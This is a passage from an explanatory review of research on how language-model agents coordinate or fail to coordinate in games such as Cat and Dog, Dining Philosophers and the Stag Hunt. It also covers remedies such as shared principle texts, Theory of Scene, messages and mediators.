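Hayler and colleagues also changed the description while keeping the payoffs the same. When the light was red or blue instead of on or off, GPT models removed the wall more often. This may be because "on" suggests that something is there, while red and blue don't suggest either animal, so the lack of a natural code is easier to notice. But the same change made Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think remove the wall less often. When playing Alice, Qwen3-14B stopped more often, taking 1 point when 5 were available, and it did so even more often when the text was translated into German. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and GPT-5 mini kept sending uninformative signals in every version.

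German causes a further problem for agents that rely on alphabetical order, because shuffling a list doesn't change that order but translating it can. Hayler and colleagues had some models write programs to play the game, and many of these programs paired the signals with the animals alphabetically. Cat comes before dog, but *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so an English program and a German one that both paired "on" with the first animal would use opposite codes and lose 10 points every time. The supplier and the retailer would not have this problem, because CSV and JSON have the same names in both languages. Even programs written from the same English text disagreed, since some put "on" before "off" and others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1.

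In another version, where the prompt told each model that its partner was an identical copy of itself, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on almost every time. This happened even though being paired with a copy should help a model with a consistent code, since the copy would share it. If Bob always guesses, an Alice that makes GPT-5.2's choices sees her average score fall from roughly 3.75 to 0.25. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall over 95% of the time when they saw a dog, but now did so about half the time.

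The models wrongly assumed that a copy would be certain to understand them. Two copies reliably give the same answer only if they get the same question, but Alice has to choose a light to stand for an animal, while Bob has to work out the animal from the light. A model can prefer one code as Alice and another as Bob.

### Do newer models play safe?

The next table shows how often three newer models removed the wall when playing Alice. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

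| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made all three models safer, and Claude Opus 5 improved by far the most. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-5 mini, whose average score with a copy of itself fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to invent a convention and assume their partner shared it.

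A low rate isn't always a failure, because Gemini 3 Pro did well with its own copy by signalling. The rates also don't show which code the newer models use, so they can't be used to calculate m. Scores from pairs of models are more informative. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination, without the shared text of principles that they tested as a remedy. Gemini 3.1 Pro as Alice scored 5 with every partner, so it must have removed the wall in all 20 games. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had relied on its own code. When any of the other three played Alice with a different model as Bob, the average score was 2.2. With five games per pairing, the individual scores are very noisy, but signalling still looks like a poor choice with an unfamiliar partner.

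### Copies that need to differ

Both players in Cat and Dog want to share a code. In an anti-coordination game, players instead gain by choosing differently. Ballestero and colleagues found that models do this less well than people. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots that start between two charging bays. Identical robots that decide at the same moment will head for the same bay, and neither can charge properly. Robots with different programs might choose different bays, but nothing guarantees it.

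The match probability M shows how far copies can get, because 1 − M is the chance that two players choose differently. For two copies of a model this is

1 − M(c, c) = 1 − Σₐ p_c(a)²

which is largest when the model spreads its choices evenly. With K options the maximum is 1 − 1/K, so two copies choosing between two options can't differ more than half the time. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general result for any number of agents. Copies can match every time by always choosing the same option, but they can never be sure to differ. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) makes a related point about agents that share one decision rule and see the same things. They can separate only if the rule includes some randomness.

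Two agents with different configurations don't face this ceiling. The squared distance between their choice probabilities raises their score here, whereas it lowers their score in a matching game. For example, two copies of the configuration that answers heads 90% of the time differ in 18% of games, and two copies of the one that answers heads 30% of the time differ in 42%, but one of each differ in 66%. An agent that always chooses CSV and one that always chooses JSON would fail every file transfer, but a pair that differed as reliably over charging bays would never choose the same bay.

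Yuan and colleagues tested copies of the same model in a game where two agents must clear eight balls from a table in ten steps. In one version, an agent gets a ball only if the other agent reaches for a different one. With the temperature at zero, the agents never finished. They reached for the same ball, switched in the same way, and collided again. Calling one agent Leader and the other Follower didn't help, because the labels didn't determine which agent should take which ball. A higher temperature sometimes led the agents to choose different balls, but it made them do worse in a second version, where both had to reach for the same ball.

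Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice didn't fully solve the problem either. The predictions were right over 90% of the time when the agents had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones. This makes sense if each agent predicts its partner's choice by working out what it would choose itself. When they have to choose differently, both then avoid the ball they predicted, so both predictions are wrong.

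### Which models can separate from their own copies?

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, compared how 13 models played games that require matching choices and games that require different ones. Each model played one-round games with two to ten actions against a copy of itself, and was told that the other player was the same model. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of taking the first option wouldn't look like coordination.

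They scored each game from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. In the simplest anti-coordination game, players get 1 each if they differ and nothing if they match. The only such equilibrium is for each player to toss a coin, so two copies of a model that differ half the time score 0. Copies that differ a quarter of the time score −0.5, and copies that never differ score −1.

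Most of the open models scored above 0 in games where both players gain from the same action, such as pure coordination and the Stag Hunt. In anti-coordination games, several scored below −0.5, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, which is worse than they would have done by choosing at random. Larger open models weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry between the copies, which had no player number to tell them apart. Symmetry can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two hosted models in the test, scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. With two actions, copies that receive the same prompt can't differ more than half the time, however well they reason. The researchers also write that they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. The two prompts therefore probably differed slightly, perhaps in the player's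 name or in whose payoff came first, and Luna used the difference while the weaker models ignored it.

If so, the result is more encouraging for capable models than the researchers' explanation suggests. But Leader and Follower labels didn't help Yuan and colleagues' agents, so a model can't use just any label to divide labour.

### One paragraph that prevented deadlock

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the Dining Philosophers, a classic computer science problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step, they all choose at the same time whether to take the left fork, take the right fork, put down their forks or wait. If all five take the left fork, the result is a deadlock, in which each philosopher holds one fork and nobody can eat.

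With the default prompt and no messages, copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs, compared with 77% for Llama 4 Maverick, 70% for Grok 4.1, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.2. Players that chose at random deadlocked in 13%. With 20 to 30 runs each, GPT-5.2 and the random players aren't clearly different. The other models did worse than chance because their copies tended to do the same thing at the same time.

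Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving all five philosophers the same text.

| System prompt | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Rules without a goal | 100% | 0 |
| Default | 90% | 0.15 |
| Default, plus advice to predict the neighbours | 5% | 0.59 |
| Default, plus advice to wait sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

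Each changed prompt had only 20 runs, so the zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, which is still far below 90%. However, the tests used one model, and the fork rule replaced the prompt's paragraph about goals instead of being added to it.

The fork rule told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left. Everyone had the same instructions, but neighbours behaved differently because their numbers differed. Giving the philosophers different prompts could have the same effect. In the classical solution, only one philosopher needs to reverse the usual order. That philosopher and one neighbour then reach for the same fork first, and only one of them can get it. At most four philosophers can then be holding a first fork, which leaves a fork free so that somebody can eat.

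The advice to sometimes wait relied on chance instead. It prevented deadlock, but the philosophers ate slightly less than random players did (0.28 meals per step against 0.30). The fork rule produced the most meals but shared them very unevenly. As in the Battle of the Sexes, a rule that settles who does what can favour one side.

### Warning some drivers and not others

With more than two agents, the best outcome may require a particular mix of choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

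When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers might see the tip and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents now used the road the tip didn't name, and the average rose to 95 minutes. The crowd they were avoiding never formed, so the next day's tip named the same road again. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by switching alone, but few did.

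In another test with 20 agents, some received the tip and warning and the others received only the previous day's travel times.

| Agents that received the warning | Average trip |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 71 minutes |
| 5 of 20 | 65 minutes |
| 10 of 20 | 69 minutes |
| 15 of 20 | 80 minutes |
| 20 of 20 | 95 minutes |

Agents that saw only the travel times chose the previously emptier road about 70% of the time, which was slightly too often. Agents with the warning chose it too rarely, about 4% of the time. If a share w of the agents gets the warning and both groups keep choosing at these rates, the agents split evenly when 0.70(1 − w) + 0.04w = 0.5, or when w is about 30%.

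Agents could also do well without variety. All 50 agents did about as well with the tip alone as 20 agents did with the best mixture. Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes, whether they saw the travel times or the tip and warning. Some people consistently chose the previously emptier road and others consistently avoided it. These habits may have kept the roads balanced, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect. The size of the warning's effect also depends on the model. The warning added time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash too, but only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even with the tip alone.

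According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), older research on such games also found that simulated populations share a limited resource well when their strategies vary, even if each strategy is simple.

Personas can help agents choose differently. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target. The only feedback was whether the sum was too high or too low. If all the agents correct by the same amount, the group overshoots, then undershoots, and so on. Giving the agents different personas made their guesses differ in stable ways, but the guesses complemented each other only when the prompt also told the agents to think about what the others might do.

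### How similar should two agents be?

The same change to a prompt can help in one game and do equal harm in another. The table shows three pairs of agents choosing between options A and B.

| How often each agent chooses A | Success when they must match | Success when they must differ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 90% and 10% | 18% | 82% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |

No single degree of similarity between agents therefore suits every task, and one job may require agents to match on some choices and differ on others. The supplier's and the retailer's agents must choose the same file format, but one has to send the file while the other waits to receive it. If both wait, or both try to send, the transfer fails even though they agree on JSON. An edit that made the agents more alike could lead them to agree on a format but also to choose the same role.

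When agents must choose differently, chance differences in how deployers configure them won't reliably solve the problem. If two agents get their configurations independently from the same pool, they will choose differently between two options at most half the time on average, which is no better than flipping two fair coins. Some pairs of configurations may do much better than this average, but others will do much worse.

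To do better than flipping coins, the agents need to share a rule that assigns the roles. Hayler and colleagues tested this with two vehicles that meet at a tunnel too narrow for both. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the vehicle heading right gives way, while in GPT-5.2's program that vehicle goes first. Each rule works if both vehicles follow it. But if Claude's program drives the vehicle heading right and GPT-5.2's drives the one heading left, both wait. If the programs swap vehicles, both vehicles try to enter the tunnel and neither can move.

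## Can deployers make choices agree across configurations?

The two vehicles at the tunnel would pass each other if both companies had installed the same right-of-way rule. But companies can't write a rule for every tunnel, file format and codebase that their agents might share with someone else's. Researchers have tested several remedies that need less agreement, from an extra instruction that one deployer can add alone to a mediator that both sides have to trust.

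### Predicting the partner first

A deployer can tell its agent to predict the partner's choice before making its own, without needing anyone else's agreement. Akata and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-4, which had failed to coordinate in the Battle of the Sexes with a simple program that alternated between the two options regardless of what GPT-4 did. GPT-4 did better when it had to predict the program's move first. Because the program never reacted to GPT-4's choices, GPT-4 only had to predict the next move correctly to know what to choose.

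The problem is harder when the partner is also predicting, and later results are mixed. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining philosophers experiment, advising agents to predict what their neighbours would do nearly eliminated deadlocks. Yuan and colleagues tested prediction in their game, where two agents have ten steps to clear eight targets. The table shows how often two copies of the same model succeeded with a plain prompt and with prediction.

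| Model | Must choose different targets | Must choose the same target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41% → 73% | 97% → 87% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 49% → 67% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93% → 87% | 83% → 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45% → 60% | 71% → 71% |

Instructing the models to predict their partner's choice helped three of them choose different targets, but it made Qwen3.5-35B worse at choosing the same target. GPT-OSS-20B showed the reverse pattern. When Qwen3.5-35B had to choose a different target from its copy, its predictions were no more accurate on later steps, after it had watched the copy, than on the first. A deployer would have to test the instruction on its own model and task before relying on it.

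### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues consider developers who don't know which tasks their agents will face. They propose that these developers agree on one short text of general rules, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. Under their hand-written version, an agent rejects any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. A signalling code is arbitrary if an equivalent code could replace it, and a division of roles is arbitrary if two players in the same position could swap. Since most actions rely on some convention, the agent has to judge whether the convention is arbitrary or essential.

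In the Cat and Dog game, this rules out the free light signal, so the best choice is to remove the wall for a sure 5 points. When Hayler and colleagues added the text to their 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, all 80 games scored exactly 5, compared with an average of 3.3 without it. Worked examples of good play from three other games raised the average only to 4.3, a gain that could be due to chance. The text also offset the harm that longer reasoning had done to GPT-5 mini, raising its score at high effort from 0.9 to 4.9.

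The results in other games were less consistent. The next table shows results for nine games between copies of the same model, first without the text and then with it. A failure is a score at or below a threshold that the researchers set for each game.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, score | Grok, failures | GPT-5.2, score | GPT-5.2, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.8 → 5.0 | 53% → 0% | 4.5 → 5.0 | 9% → 0% |
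| Ten-round version | 95.8 → 50.0 | 4% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% |
| Ten rounds, scrambled signals | 82.0 → 49.6 | 8% → 4% | 77.0 → 49.9 | 14% → 2% |
| Card game, one best code | 7.4 → 8.2 | 23% → 5% | 8.9 → 7.6 | 10% → 18% |
| Card game, two equal codes | 7.8 → 7.8 | 21% → 3% | 7.9 → 7.2 | 20% → 13% |
| Fragile bridge | −149.7 → −15.9 | 14% → 30% | −13.0 → −13.7 | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow tunnel | −5.6 → −5.9 | 0% → 0% | −8.9 → −8.4 | 2% → 2% |
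| Number grid | 0.62 → 0.97 | 34% → 3% | 0.78 → 0.84 | 22% → 16% |
| Levers | 6.1 → 6.3 | 2% → 2% | 7.2 → 6.9 | 2% → 2% |

Failures became rarer in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2, but these counts overstate the benefit. In the ten-round version of Cat and Dog, playing safe in every round earns 50, just above the failure threshold of 49.5. The text eliminated failures there by stopping the agents from building a code that had earned Grok nearly twice as much. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they prefer agents that coordinate too little to agents that gamble on a code their partner may not share.

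The problem is different in the bridge game, where two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, so one has to go first. A collapse deducts 1,000 points. With the text, Grok's average score is too high for the bridge to have collapsed even once in 50 games, but failures doubled because each agent waited for the other to step on. Either agent could have gone first, which makes the roles interchangeable, so an agent that rejects all such roles has no reason to start.

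The text can also make agents give up a convention they do share. Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs to play the card game with two equal codes. Without the text, programs by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10, because almost all paired the options in alphabetical order. With the text, the average fell to 7.1, below the 8 available from a safe move.

This matters for the stock list, where there is no safe option and any reason for preferring JSON to CSV is arbitrary. Yuan and colleagues tested the same text on Qwen3.5-35B in their target game. When both agents had to choose the same target, they succeeded 67% of the time with the text and 97% with a plain prompt. The text is therefore most useful when the agents have no shared habit and can fall back on a safe option.

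Hayler and colleagues also automated the search for better texts. GPT-5.4 repeatedly edited a text by adding, removing or rewording a point. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for the bridge game and Cat and Dog, and a critic revised them to comply with each text. The search scored each text by how well separately written programs played together, and it favoured texts that no other text beat across the two games. Feeding examples of failed games back into the search didn't help, and often produced texts that fitted those failures too closely.

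The resulting text is about a third as long as the hand-written one. An agent following it prefers actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and avoids those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Grok did better with this text than with the hand-written one when it chose its moves directly, although the search had used only programs. Programs written by different models also worked together slightly better. But neither text raised scores in a small version of the card game Hanabi.

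### Reading roles from the situation

Yuan and colleagues' own remedy, Theory of Scene, replaces predictions about the partner with a fixed series of steps:

1. The agent describes the current situation.
2. It decides whether the players' roles already divide the work or whether their work overlaps.
3. It decides whether the players must take each target together, split the targets between them, or work in stages.
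4. It works out a division of labour for the whole team and does the part that belongs to its own role.

Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B using this method cleared all the targets in at least 99% of games, whether they had to choose the same targets, different ones or a mixture. When agents combined the two methods, going through the second and third steps but still basing their choice on a prediction, they succeeded in only 69% of same-target games.

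The method also worked with unfamiliar partners. The table gives average success over the three kinds of game when one agent ran on Qwen3.5-35B.

| Partner | Predicting the partner | Theory of Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same method | 71% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B, same method | 84% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, same method | 66% | 98% |
| Same model, plain prompt | 81% | 97% |

The last row is the most encouraging for deployers because only one of the two agents used the method. Part of that success came from the agents being different from each other, which helps when they must make different choices. Two agents with a plain prompt succeeded 65% of the time, while a plain agent paired with a predicting one succeeded between 81% and 89% of the time. Theory of Scene did better than both of these pairings.

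These agents had ten steps, so they could recover from an early clash. When they had to choose different targets, 15% of steps achieved nothing even with Theory of Scene. If they had only one step, each of those would be a failure. Mistakes can also be irreversible in longer games. In a game where five agents draw on a shared resource that grows back, the resource lasted for 85% of the rounds on average with Theory of Scene and 32% with prediction. When it ran out, it was usually because the agents divided up the whole stock in a single round instead of the half they could safely take.

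Deployers who both want to use the method must agree on its wording and on public roles that tell their agents apart. With the temperature at zero and identical role descriptions, pairs that had to choose different targets succeeded in only 0.7% of games. Calling the agents A0 and A1 raised this to 93%, and Leader and Follower to 100%. The Leader and Follower labels had not helped with a plain prompt, so the agents needed both the labels and a way to use them. If two companies each called their own agent the Leader, the labels would no longer tell the agents apart. In the stock list case, "supplier" and "retailer" would be natural roles.

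Theory of Scene also worked when the agents' lists were in different orders. When Yuan and colleagues reversed one agent's list, and warned both agents that the orders might differ, the success rate in same-target games fell from 97% to 0% for pairs with a plain prompt. Pairs using Theory of Scene still succeeded in 93% of games. The method calls for a standard ordering of the targets, and in the scene with coloured balls the agents sorted the names alphabetically in 62% of their decisions. Alphabetical order is a convention they already knew, and it might fail if one agent's list were in another language.

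### One word before choosing

Agents can avoid much of this guesswork by talking. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested minimal communication in a three-round Stag Hunt with four players. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting stag has the higher expected score only if the chance that all three others hunt stag is above 30%. If the others choose independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must do so at least 67% of the time.

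The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without messages, they cooperated 0% of the time. When each could first broadcast one non-binding word, they cooperated 96.7% of the time. Groups of two pairs from the same model family cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them. In rounds where the players cooperated, 73% of the messages were the word "stag". Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

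A rate of zero probably means that everyone hunted hare, which is also an equilibrium. If so, the silent groups' choices matched but led to the worse outcome. Some of the gain could also come from differences in the prompts' wording. Players in the silent groups were asked to consider the risk of coordination failure, while players in the message phase were told to send a word that would help them coordinate.

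Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, but they tested these three OpenAI models in a public goods game with punishment. The game multiplied contributions by 4 and split them among four players, so players got back every token they gave and contributing cost them nothing. Messages raised contributions from 0% to 100%. With a multiplier of 1.6, which makes contributing costly, messages raised the original four models' contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered their average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens, because other players exploited and punished those who announced that they would cooperate.

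The Stag Hunt has one best outcome, so every player had the same message to send. The agents exchanging the stock list have no obvious format to name. If both send a message at once and one names CSV while the other names JSON, they still haven't agreed. Their deployers would need to agree on a channel, on which agent speaks first, and that the other will follow. That is little to agree on, but the agents must be in contact before they choose. In Buscemi and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes, where each player preferred a different match, exchanging messages helped GPT-4o only a little.

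### A mediator, a message or a contract

Cobben and colleagues tested what models do when they believe such arrangements exist. They added a short passage to each story and had six models play against copies of themselves. In the message version, each player read that the other had privately said it intended to take a particular action. In the contract version, a binding agreement committed the other player to that action. In the mediator version, a respected third party recommended an action to the reader. The players never exchanged messages. The researchers chose the actions from the outcome that was best for both sides under a standard welfare measure.

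The models reached the best joint outcome in 62% of the original stories. The mediator raised this to 93%. Contracts raised the original rate by 3 points, the smallest gain of the five arrangements tested, which also included payments and penalties.

In the game of Chicken, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, because many players went straight when each read that the other would swerve. The contract and message passages state the partner's action, while the mediator passage states the reader's own. This difference doesn't matter in a matching game, where a player who knows the partner will choose JSON has reason to choose it too. But in Chicken, a player who knows the partner will swerve has reason to go straight.

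Some of these crashes come from the experiment's setup. Each player read that the other was bound by a contract, but not that it was bound itself. A real contract would have prevented the crashes if the companies had enforced it. But an unenforced promise could cause crashes too, if each agent trusts the other's word and takes advantage of it.

The mediator result mainly shows that models follow a recommendation from a trusted source. Companies would still have to agree on the mediator, give it enough information about both sides, and let it contact both agents before they act. For the stock list, a mediator that recommended JSON to both agents would serve the same purpose as an agreement between the companies to use JSON.

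### Training for consistency

Before deployment, developers could also train a model to make the same choice when only the wording or the persona changes. This approach, known as consistency training, would not require deployers of the same model to agree with each other. Hayler and colleagues suggest something similar, training models to comply with a shared text, but leave it for future work.

Making each model consistent would not by itself make different models agree. Suppose one developer's model chooses CSV 60% of the time across different prompts, and another's chooses it 40% of the time. Two agents on the first model match 52% of the time, and one of each matches 48% of the time. If training made each model always give its more common answer, the first rate would rise to 100% and the second would fall to 0%. The developers would also have to train their models towards the same answers.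 And they would have to distinguish changes in wording that should affect a choice, such as a new fact about who gets hurt, from those that shouldn't.

### Is a shared text just another agreement?

Most of these remedies face the same objection, that two companies able to agree on a text, a set of roles or a mediator could simply agree on JSON. The 80 perfect games of Cat and Dog show that models can follow a shared instruction. They don't show that the conventions models learned in pretraining are enough, and the same models did much worse without the instruction.

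The objection is right about what the experiments show, but it understates the value of a general text. An agreement to use JSON doesn't help agents choose a date format, whereas companies could adopt a general text once, before they know which agents theirs will meet or what the task will be. Yuan and colleagues used the same description of their method, word for word, in their target game, the shared-resource game and a cooking game, and it did well in all three. Hayler and colleagues' text is weaker evidence that a general text is useful, because it helped in some games and did harm in others.

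A general text also leaves gaps, which models fill with existing habits, such as alphabetical order. For the stock list, a useful text might tell agents to take a safe option if there is one and otherwise to choose the option whose English name comes first alphabetically. Agents with the supplier's and the retailer's prompts would then both choose CSV. The agreement would consist of that one sentence, which models would apply using knowledge from pretraining.

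### Would a remedy survive two different personas?

None of these experiments gave two agents conflicting personas and then tested whether a remedy brought their choices back together. Yuan and colleagues came closest by varying the partner's model and method, but their agents' prompts otherwise differed only in the line naming the role. Cobben and colleagues varied the remedy rather than the players, writing each passage in four styles, from formal to moralising. Aharon and colleagues' culture prompt helped models match, but it gave both players the same persona.

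Personas may still keep agents' choices from agreeing. An agent with a risk-taking persona might send the light signal in Cat and Dog despite the shared text, and one whose system prompt describes it as a born leader might not act as the Follower. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's climate game, groups with personas hardly ever reached the equilibrium in the scenarios that favoured polluting, even when they could see the payoffs.

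The remedy would be easy to test. Researchers could pair the careful auditor with the cheerful shop assistant, and each persona with a copy of itself, first without the shared text and then with it. If the remedy works, the mixed pair should match about as often as the copies do once they all have the text. The copies should also match at least as often as before, since a text that made every agent choose at random would also remove the difference between mixed pairs and copies.
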